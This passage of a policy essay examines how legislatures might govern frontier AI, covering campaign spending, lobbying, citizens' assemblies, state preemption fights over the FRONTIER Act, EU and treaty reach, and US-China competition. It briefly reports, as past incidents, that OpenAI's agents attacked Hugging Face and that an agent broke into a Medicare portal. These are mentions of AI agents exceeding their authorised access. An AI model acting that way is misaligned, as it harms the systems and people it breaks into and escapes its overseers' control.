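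Campaign money may matter most after the election. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. A meeting doesn't guarantee a vote, but a company that gets one can propose a change to a clause that nobody else is following.

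Campaign spending could influence legislators through fear, without any meeting. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" members into avoiding AI regulation. Other members of Congress will certainly have noticed what happened to Bores. But Alex Jacquez of the progressive Groundwork Collective thinks members will now be more afraid of voters than of pro-AI spending, NDTV Profit reports. Florida's governor-elect, Byron Donalds, received over $2 million in support from Leading the Future and then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

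A good test of whether AI-related donations influence members of Congress would compare how recipients and similar non-recipients vote on a specific clause. Donors choose candidates who already agree with them, so researchers would also need to know each member's position before the donations. Nobody can run this test yet because Congress hasn't voted on a frontier AI bill.

### Lobbying

Direct lobbying costs much less than elections. The campaign against Bores alone cost more than four times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $1.76 million that year, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $24 million. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023.

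The side that spends more on lobbying doesn't reliably win. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the richer side had only a small advantage. The side defending existing policy had a much larger one, because most proposals fail. There is almost no federal regulation of frontier AI, and opponents of a bill need only 41 senators to block it. A company that wants no federal rules can therefore prevent them without spending much, which makes it notable when companies ask for rules.

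### When developers ask for rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules, Reuters reported. The call came two months after the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and on the same day that Senator Hawley sent his 16 questions.

OpenAI's record gives reasons to doubt its public support for regulation. Sam Altman, its chief executive, suggested licensing powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to keep its general-purpose models out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that frontier safety was a matter for Congress. For the 2026 midterms, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation. He dropped plans to give the same amount again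 after many OpenAI employees objected.

A company's request for regulation can be self-interested and still be good policy. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the laws closed their legal competitors. OpenAI probably wants to avoid a disaster, but it would also like one set of rules and may prefer that Congress write them while the company still has influence over the text. Anthropic's employees may also sincerely fear a catastrophe, and rules to prevent one would impose costs on the company's rivals too.

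Legislators can't read an executive's mind, but they can read the clauses the company asks for:

| Clause | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Federal duties are at least as strict as the state laws they displace | State laws fall before any federal duty applies |
| Who is covered | The company asking, from the start | Mostly its smaller rivals |
| Liability | A company that follows the rules can still be sued | Following the rules is a complete defence |
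| Outside checks | The government assigns the checker and sees the full results | The company chooses the checker and edits the report |
| Fines | They rise with revenue | A fixed sum the company would barely notice |

Preemption is probably the most revealing issue. Lori Trahan told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard is "a moratorium", and that she would not sign such a bill. Two technology trade groups, BSA and ITI, supported her June draft with Obernolte, which combined federal duties with a three-year limit on preemption. Legislators could learn more by asking the same groups whether they would still support the draft without its preemption clause. Some would have a fair reason to say no, since conflicting rules cost money, but losing all interest in safety at that point would show that a group had little to begin with.

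### Asking a random sample of citizens

A poll records what people think before they have looked into a question. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot get time and expert evidence to consider the question, then make recommendations.

In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online public discussion about AI-generated scams. Fraudsters were running advertisements with fake videos of celebrities recommending investments. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and selected about 450 volunteers who roughly matched the population. They discussed the problem in video groups of about ten, using Stanford University software that managed the speaking order, and questioned experts. They broadly agreed that online platforms should verify advertisers' identities and share liability for people's losses if they fail to remove fraudulent advertisements.

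Taiwan's parliament passed an anti-fraud law in July with versions of both measures. The ministry had wanted to act anyway, so the citizens' assembly may have changed little in the law's text. The assembly probably made the law easier to defend against the platforms, because legislators could point to what ordinary people had chosen after hearing the objections. Fraud was also an easy subject because almost everyone opposes it.

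Belgium's government brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens for three weekends between February and April 2024 to discuss AI in the EU. The panel met too late to affect the AI Act, Europe's most important AI law, because negotiators had settled it in December 2023.

Voters can't remove the members of a citizens' assembly, and whoever picks its experts can influence the result. An assembly should therefore advise legislators, not replace them. On frontier AI, its best use might be to consider how high to set a ceiling on catastrophic risk. Few people can say in a phone poll whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year is acceptable, but assembly members could form a view over three weekends.

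### Letters that nobody wrote

Members of the public can also write to their representatives. In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether legislators could tell emails written by people from those written by AI. They sent more than 32,000 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators on six subjects, including guns, health care and schools. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. The researchers then counted replies, assuming that an office that suspected a fake wouldn't answer.

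On three subjects, legislators answered human-written and machine-written emails at about the same rate. On the other three, the reply rate for machine-written emails was only about two percentage points lower on average. A reply is a weak measure of trust, because a busy office may send a standard answer without reading closely. The experiment also didn't test whether the emails changed anyone's mind. It did show that legislators' offices could not reliably filter out machine-written emails in 2020. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so offices would presumably do worse now.

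Fake mail to government predates language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million public comments on internet regulation. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that a campaign funded by broadband companies had also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress. Identical wording across thousands of letters was one of the few clues staff had, and language models remove it because they can word each letter differently.

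Legislators' offices can check that a letter writer exists and lives in the district, though this takes staff time and discourages some real constituents. They could also stop counting letters as a measure of opinion and instead read them for facts that a poll would miss, such as what happened to a particular person's job application. A false story can still get through, but an office can investigate one story much more easily than 10,000 identical opinions. Public meetings are harder to fake than letters, at least for now.

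## Whether one legislature can act alone

A legislature can do what its voters want and still fail to protect them, because AI built under another country's laws can harm them too. Strict rules may also drive developers to a country with looser ones. If every legislature fears this, each relaxes its rules to keep up with the others, which economists call a race to the bottom.

### Two legislatures and a repeal

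Suppose countries A and B both have strict AI laws, and both parliaments are considering repealing them. If only one does, AI investment worth $5 billion a year moves to that country from the other. Each repeal also makes accidents more likely, and because accidents spread across borders, it costs each country $3 billion a year in expected damage. The table gives A's result first, then B's, in billions of dollars a year compared with keeping both laws.

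| | B keeps its law | B repeals |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its law | 0, 0 | −8, +2 |
| A repeals | +2, −8 | −6, −6 |

Whatever B does, A is $2 billion better off if it repeals, because the investment is worth $5 billion and the extra damage at home costs $3 billion. B's parliament reasons the same way. So both repeal, the investment stays where it was, and each country loses $6 billion a year.

The result depends on whether the investment is worth more than the extra damage at home. If a repeal cost each country $6 billion in damage instead of $3 billion, both parliaments would keep their laws without any treaty. Legislators who believe that AI could kill millions of their own voters therefore have little reason to join the race. But even if A is right to keep its law on its own, it would still suffer if B repealed by mistake.

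Investment may also move less than legislators fear. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research on environmental rules in 2017 and found that strict rules pushed some polluting production elsewhere, but had little effect compared with other influences on where companies operate. Software moves more easily than a cement works, though frontier developers also need scarce engineers and large amounts of electricity.

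A legislature with a large market can also avoid this problem by regulating whatever companies sell there, wherever they make it. A developer then gains little by moving to B, because it must still follow A's rules to reach A's customers. If only $1 billion of investment would move, A loses $2 billion by repealing. The political scientist David Vogel described a similar case in *Trading Up* (1995). California's strict limits on car exhaust spread to other states because carmakers wanted to keep selling in California. This doesn't work for a small market like Malta, where a developer could stop selling instead of following the rules.

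Some rules are also worth having whatever other countries do. A duty to protect model weights from theft makes it harder for foreign spies to copy a model, and a government that requires incident reports gets warning of problems. If such a rule drove away $500 million of investment and prevented $1 billion of damage at home, a parliament should pass it even if no other country did.

### How far EU law reaches

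The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence on companies abroad the "Brussels effect". She argues that it depends on a large market, a regulator with the skill and will to be strict, and customers who can't easily move away. Companies must also find it cheaper to sell one product everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe.

That last condition splits AI in two. Training a frontier model is so expensive that no developer wants to train a second one for Europe, so a European rule about testing the model should benefit Americans as well. But a developer can switch a feature off in Europe with little effort. Past disputes with European regulators have produced both outcomes:

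| Company | What it did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2018 | Gave customers the main rights in the EU's new privacy law | Worldwide |
| Facebook, 2018 | Moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe off its Irish terms, away from the same law | Outside Europe |
| OpenAI, 2023, after Italy blocked ChatGPT | Let users turn off their chat history | Worldwide |
| OpenAI, 2023, same dispute | Added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training | Europe |
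| Meta, 2024 | Refused to license its Llama 3.2 image-reading models to people and companies based in the EU | Withheld from Europe |
| Apple, 2024–25 | Released its AI features on iPhones about five months after the American launch | Delayed in Europe |
| OpenAI, 2024–25 | Released its video generator Sora nearly three months late | Delayed in Europe |

Most of these disputes were about privacy or competition law, not the AI Act, and most of the delays lasted only months. OpenAI might also have offered the chat-history setting without pressure from Italy.

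There is little evidence that the AI Act has changed practice worldwide. Most leading developers signed its code of practice, which requires them to write safety frameworks, but 16 companies had already promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish such frameworks. The code probably made those promises harder to abandon. Since the Act mainly concerns models that developers put on the European market, it gives the EU much less power over a model that a Californian company uses only internally, like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

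Other legislatures have borrowed from the Act with mixed results. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" AI, while Japan chose to impose almost no enforceable duties. Colorado's 2024 law also focused on high-risk uses, but the state replaced it before it took full effect. The EU has postponed its own high-risk rules. The EU can set minimum standards for models sold in Europe, but Europeans still depend on American law to govern what happens inside American laboratories.

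### The fight over preemption

American states face the same competition as countries, except that Congress can end it by overriding state law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. It would have blocked state rules on hiring software as well as frontier models, according to ABC News' *House GOP includes a 10-year ban on US states regulating AI*. Hung (2026) points out that the clause would have barred state laws whether or not they conflicted with federal policy, and put no federal oversight in their place.

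Senate rules keep general policy changes out of budget bills, so senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin suggests, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal after a compromise fell apart. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed.

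Trump then acted without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, could not cancel state AI laws, but it told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws that conflict with national policy and withhold some broadband funds from states with such laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

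States mostly kept pursuing AI regulation. By June 2026, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, including some from Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026). The newspaper found no sign that the administration had sued a state, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) mentions suits by Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department over Colorado's law. The suits evidently influenced Colorado's legislature even though no court ruled on the law, which the state replaced on 14 May with a milder one based on giving people notice.

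On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The proposal described a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC probably has the better argument, because a policy statement does not bind courts and after *Loper Bright* they don't have to defer to the FTC. The statement could still encourage companies to sue.

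That leaves Congress, where a June draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it, Broadband Breakfast reports.

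Section 9(b) of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), which followed in July, is narrower. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. But it drops the three-year limit, so the ban would last until Congress repealed it.

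The word "new" is also unclear. It could mean obligations that states create after the federal law passes, in which case California's SB 53 would survive. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. If Congress wants to displace those laws, it should name them instead of leaving the question to a judge.

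On 19 November, Trahan switched to floor preemption, under which state laws stronger than the federal one survive and weaker ones give way.

### Many rulebooks or one

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Keith reports that Fiefia wants states to test different approaches so that Congress can build on them. Fiefia said that a three-year freeze on state rules would be "a lifetime in AI". States also move faster than Congress, which has still not voted on a frontier bill. California passed SB 53 a year after the governor vetoed its stricter predecessor.

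The speed argument is convincing, but the argument that states can serve as laboratories is weaker for frontier AI than for most subjects. If California requires incident reports within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, a developer will probably prepare for the shorter deadline everywhere, so nobody learns how well the longer one would work. Serious incidents are also too rare for a comparison of two states to show much. States can run much better experiments on hiring software, because thousands of employers in each state make hiring decisions every day.

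The main arguments for one rulebook are cost and that AI crosses borders. As Obernolte and Trahan write in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the risks "don't stop at state lines". That is a good reason to pass a federal law, since a pathogen made with the help of a model in Texas would kill people in Ohio, but it does not by itself justify removing a stronger state law. A better reason to remove one is that a Californian rule on training a model affects every American who uses it, and the roughly 88% of Americans who live outside California can vote for Congress but have no say in that rule.

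According to Broadband Breakfast, the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, though only about one in nine passed. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save $600 billion is not credible, but companies do spend money on understanding 50 sets of rules. Most of those rules concern how businesses use AI, and Section 9 does not affect them, so the conflict between age checks and privacy rules that CCIA's president complains about would remain. Section 9 would mainly spare a handful of rich developers from following three similar frontier laws.

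### One state law under both kinds of preemption

California could, for example, amend SB 53 to cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current threshold.

| Clause | Federal bill | Section 9(b), as the sponsors read it | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish and follow a safety plan | Similar duty, with minimum requirements | Falls | Mostly falls |
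| Developers report serious incidents within 15 days | 72 hours | Falls | Falls for developers the federal law covers |
| Protection for staff who report catastrophic risks | None in the sponsors' summary | Probably survives, as it is outside the three areas | Survives |
| Invented amendment: duties start at 10^25 operations | Duties start at 10^26 | Falls | Survives |

Much of the present state law would be displaced either way, because the federal bill is stricter. The effect on the hypothetical amendment matters more. Under the amended state law, a firm that earns $300 million a year and has trained a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would have to report new models and serious incidents. Under Section 9(b), it would have no duties to either California or the federal government, because the ban on state duties covers anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties begin at 10^26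 operations. Congress would have removed the state's rule without replacing it. Under a federal floor, the firm would still have to report to California within 15 days, which is slower than the federal deadline but better than no report.

A federal floor needs a clear method for deciding whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. A state law might have a slower deadline but wider coverage, and if courts compare whole statutes, companies could wait years to learn whether it is more protective. Courts should compare one duty at a time, for each kind of developer. Congress already uses a floor for medical privacy, where state rules survive if they are "more stringent" than the federal ones, and federal regulations define that phrase.

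CCIA may fairly object that a floor leaves companies with several sets of rules. Congress could limit the number as it did for car exhaust, where California can seek permission to set stricter standards and other states can copy them but not write their own, so carmakers face at most two standards. But this arrangement is not secure, since Congress and President Trump cancelled several of California's permissions in 2025.

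With those limits, a federal floor is the better choice. It gives Ohio a minimum standard and lets California respond to a new danger while Congress is deadlocked. If Congress still prefers full preemption, it should at least apply the ban on state laws only to developers that the federal law regulates, and set an end date.

### Treaties

No legislature can preempt a foreign law, so the nearest equivalent between countries is a treaty. The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Britain, the United States and the EU signed on the first day, but a signature alone does not make the convention binding.

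The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including three Council members, ratify it. At the start of 2026, 16 months after it opened for signature, it did not have those ratifications. Slow parliaments are one cause of such delays, but governments can also cause them by waiting to ask parliaments for approval.

The convention would do little about extreme risks even if it entered into force. It requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public bodies use AI. Each country can choose whether to apply the same obligations to private companies or take other suitable measures. The convention also exempts national defence and lets countries exempt activities that protect national security. It is worth approving as a human rights treaty, but legislators should not treat it as a limit on frontier AI.

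Legislators can also bargain when they approve a treaty. The US Senate attached 28 conditions when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997. Congress did not pass the law that let international inspectors into private chemical plants until October 1998, and the first of these inspections in the United States took place only in 2000. The law also let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which weakened the treaty. An AI treaty that allowed inspections of data centres would need similar national laws, so legislators could start drafting them while diplomats negotiate.

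Between summits, legislators can ask ministers whether the promises made at the last one have been kept. After the Seoul summit, any member of parliament could have asked which of the 16 companies that made commitments there had published a safety framework, and whether the government thought those frameworks were any good. Asking takes little effort, and ministers who expect the question are more likely to find out the answer.

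### The Inter-Parliamentary Union's declarations

Legislators also make international statements of their own. In October 2024 the IPU Assembly in Geneva adopted a resolution on AI's effects on democracy, human rights and the rule of law. It called on parliaments to write legal frameworks for AI. Michelle Rempel Garner, the Canadian member who later warned the IPU about entry-level jobs, was one of the resolution's two rapporteurs.

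The following year, more than 200 parliamentarians and staff from 65 countries met in Malaysia and issued the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Kuala Lumpur Declaration* (2025), dated 30 November. It calls for governments and companies to agree quickly on safety measures and on red lines that AI must not cross. It also calls for an equal voice for the Global South and rejects "the concentration of power in the hands of a few actors".

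Its 13 recommendations are much milder. Six deal with parliaments' own knowledge, contacts and use of AI, including a shared AI platform to help members with casework and drafting. Under others, parliaments would review existing laws, hold inquiries into gender bias and create bodies to scrutinise AI. None mentions red lines, and only one is mainly about taking part in international talks on AI governance.

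The declaration asked parliaments to report their progress by 1 June 2026 and the organisers to publish a status report by 1 August. It is unclear whether that report appeared. The IPU's online list of parliamentary actions doesn't show which parliaments followed which recommendation.

Such declarations bind nobody. The participants in Kuala Lumpur, some of whom were staff, could not have committed their parliaments to anything. Wording from non-binding texts does sometimes end up in law. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe convention both define AI in nearly the same words as the non-binding principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But governments wrote those principles, and it is far easier to agree on a definition than to agree to stop a profitable activity.

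A declaration is most useful to a legislator in a small parliament with no AI specialists, who can use it to ask for a committee or a training budget. It probably has almost no influence on frontier developers. The IPU could improve it by publishing a table that shows each parliament's answer to each of the 13 recommendations, and where a parliament has not answered.

### Competition with China

For American legislators, the other country in the game is usually China. Erin Houchin defended the June draft by saying that America should not fall behind China through "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. If the first country to build a much stronger model gains a lasting military advantage, the reward for relaxing the rules is far more than the $5 billion in the example above, and even a careful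 legislature may relax them.

The argument is strong against a long pause that binds only the United States, but weak against most safety duties. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of more than $3.3 billion a year. Outside checks costing $50 million a year would be at most 1.5% of that spending. Waiting for permission to release a model could cost more, but the company and the armed forces could still use the model in the meantime. Duties to protect model weights help the United States against China, because stealing a model is much cheaper than building one.

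China also regulates its own companies. It has required security reviews of many public chatbots since 2023, largely to control what they say about politics. Those rules are little evidence of how carefully Chinese laboratories handle dangerous capabilities, but they show that the Chinese government is willing to slow its developers down for its own reasons.

Congress can influence the race more directly by restricting chip sales. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce Department records released in November showed approval of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, although none had shipped by then. Leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The United States can impose such restrictions largely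 alone because its companies design most of the best AI chips. But the restrictions would also give China more reason to make its own chips, and might make Beijing less willing to cooperate on safety.

Some cooperation has begun. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November. Neither government has accepted a limit on its models, so the dialogue does not yet resolve Houchin's worry, but the two governments have to talk before they can agree on limits. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline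 in June 1963, and less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests.

Legislators don't take part in the dialogue. If it produced a treaty, approval would take 67 votes with every senator present, so the 56 Democrats would need at least 11 Republicans to join them. A non-binding understanding would need no vote. But under a law passed in 2022, the administration must send Congress the text of important non-binding arrangements with other countries, and the leaders of the foreign affairs committees can request others. In January, the new Democratic chairs could ask for whatever the two governments have agreed about reporting AI incidents, and find out whether an American company would have to tell the US government about an incident before the government could tell China.
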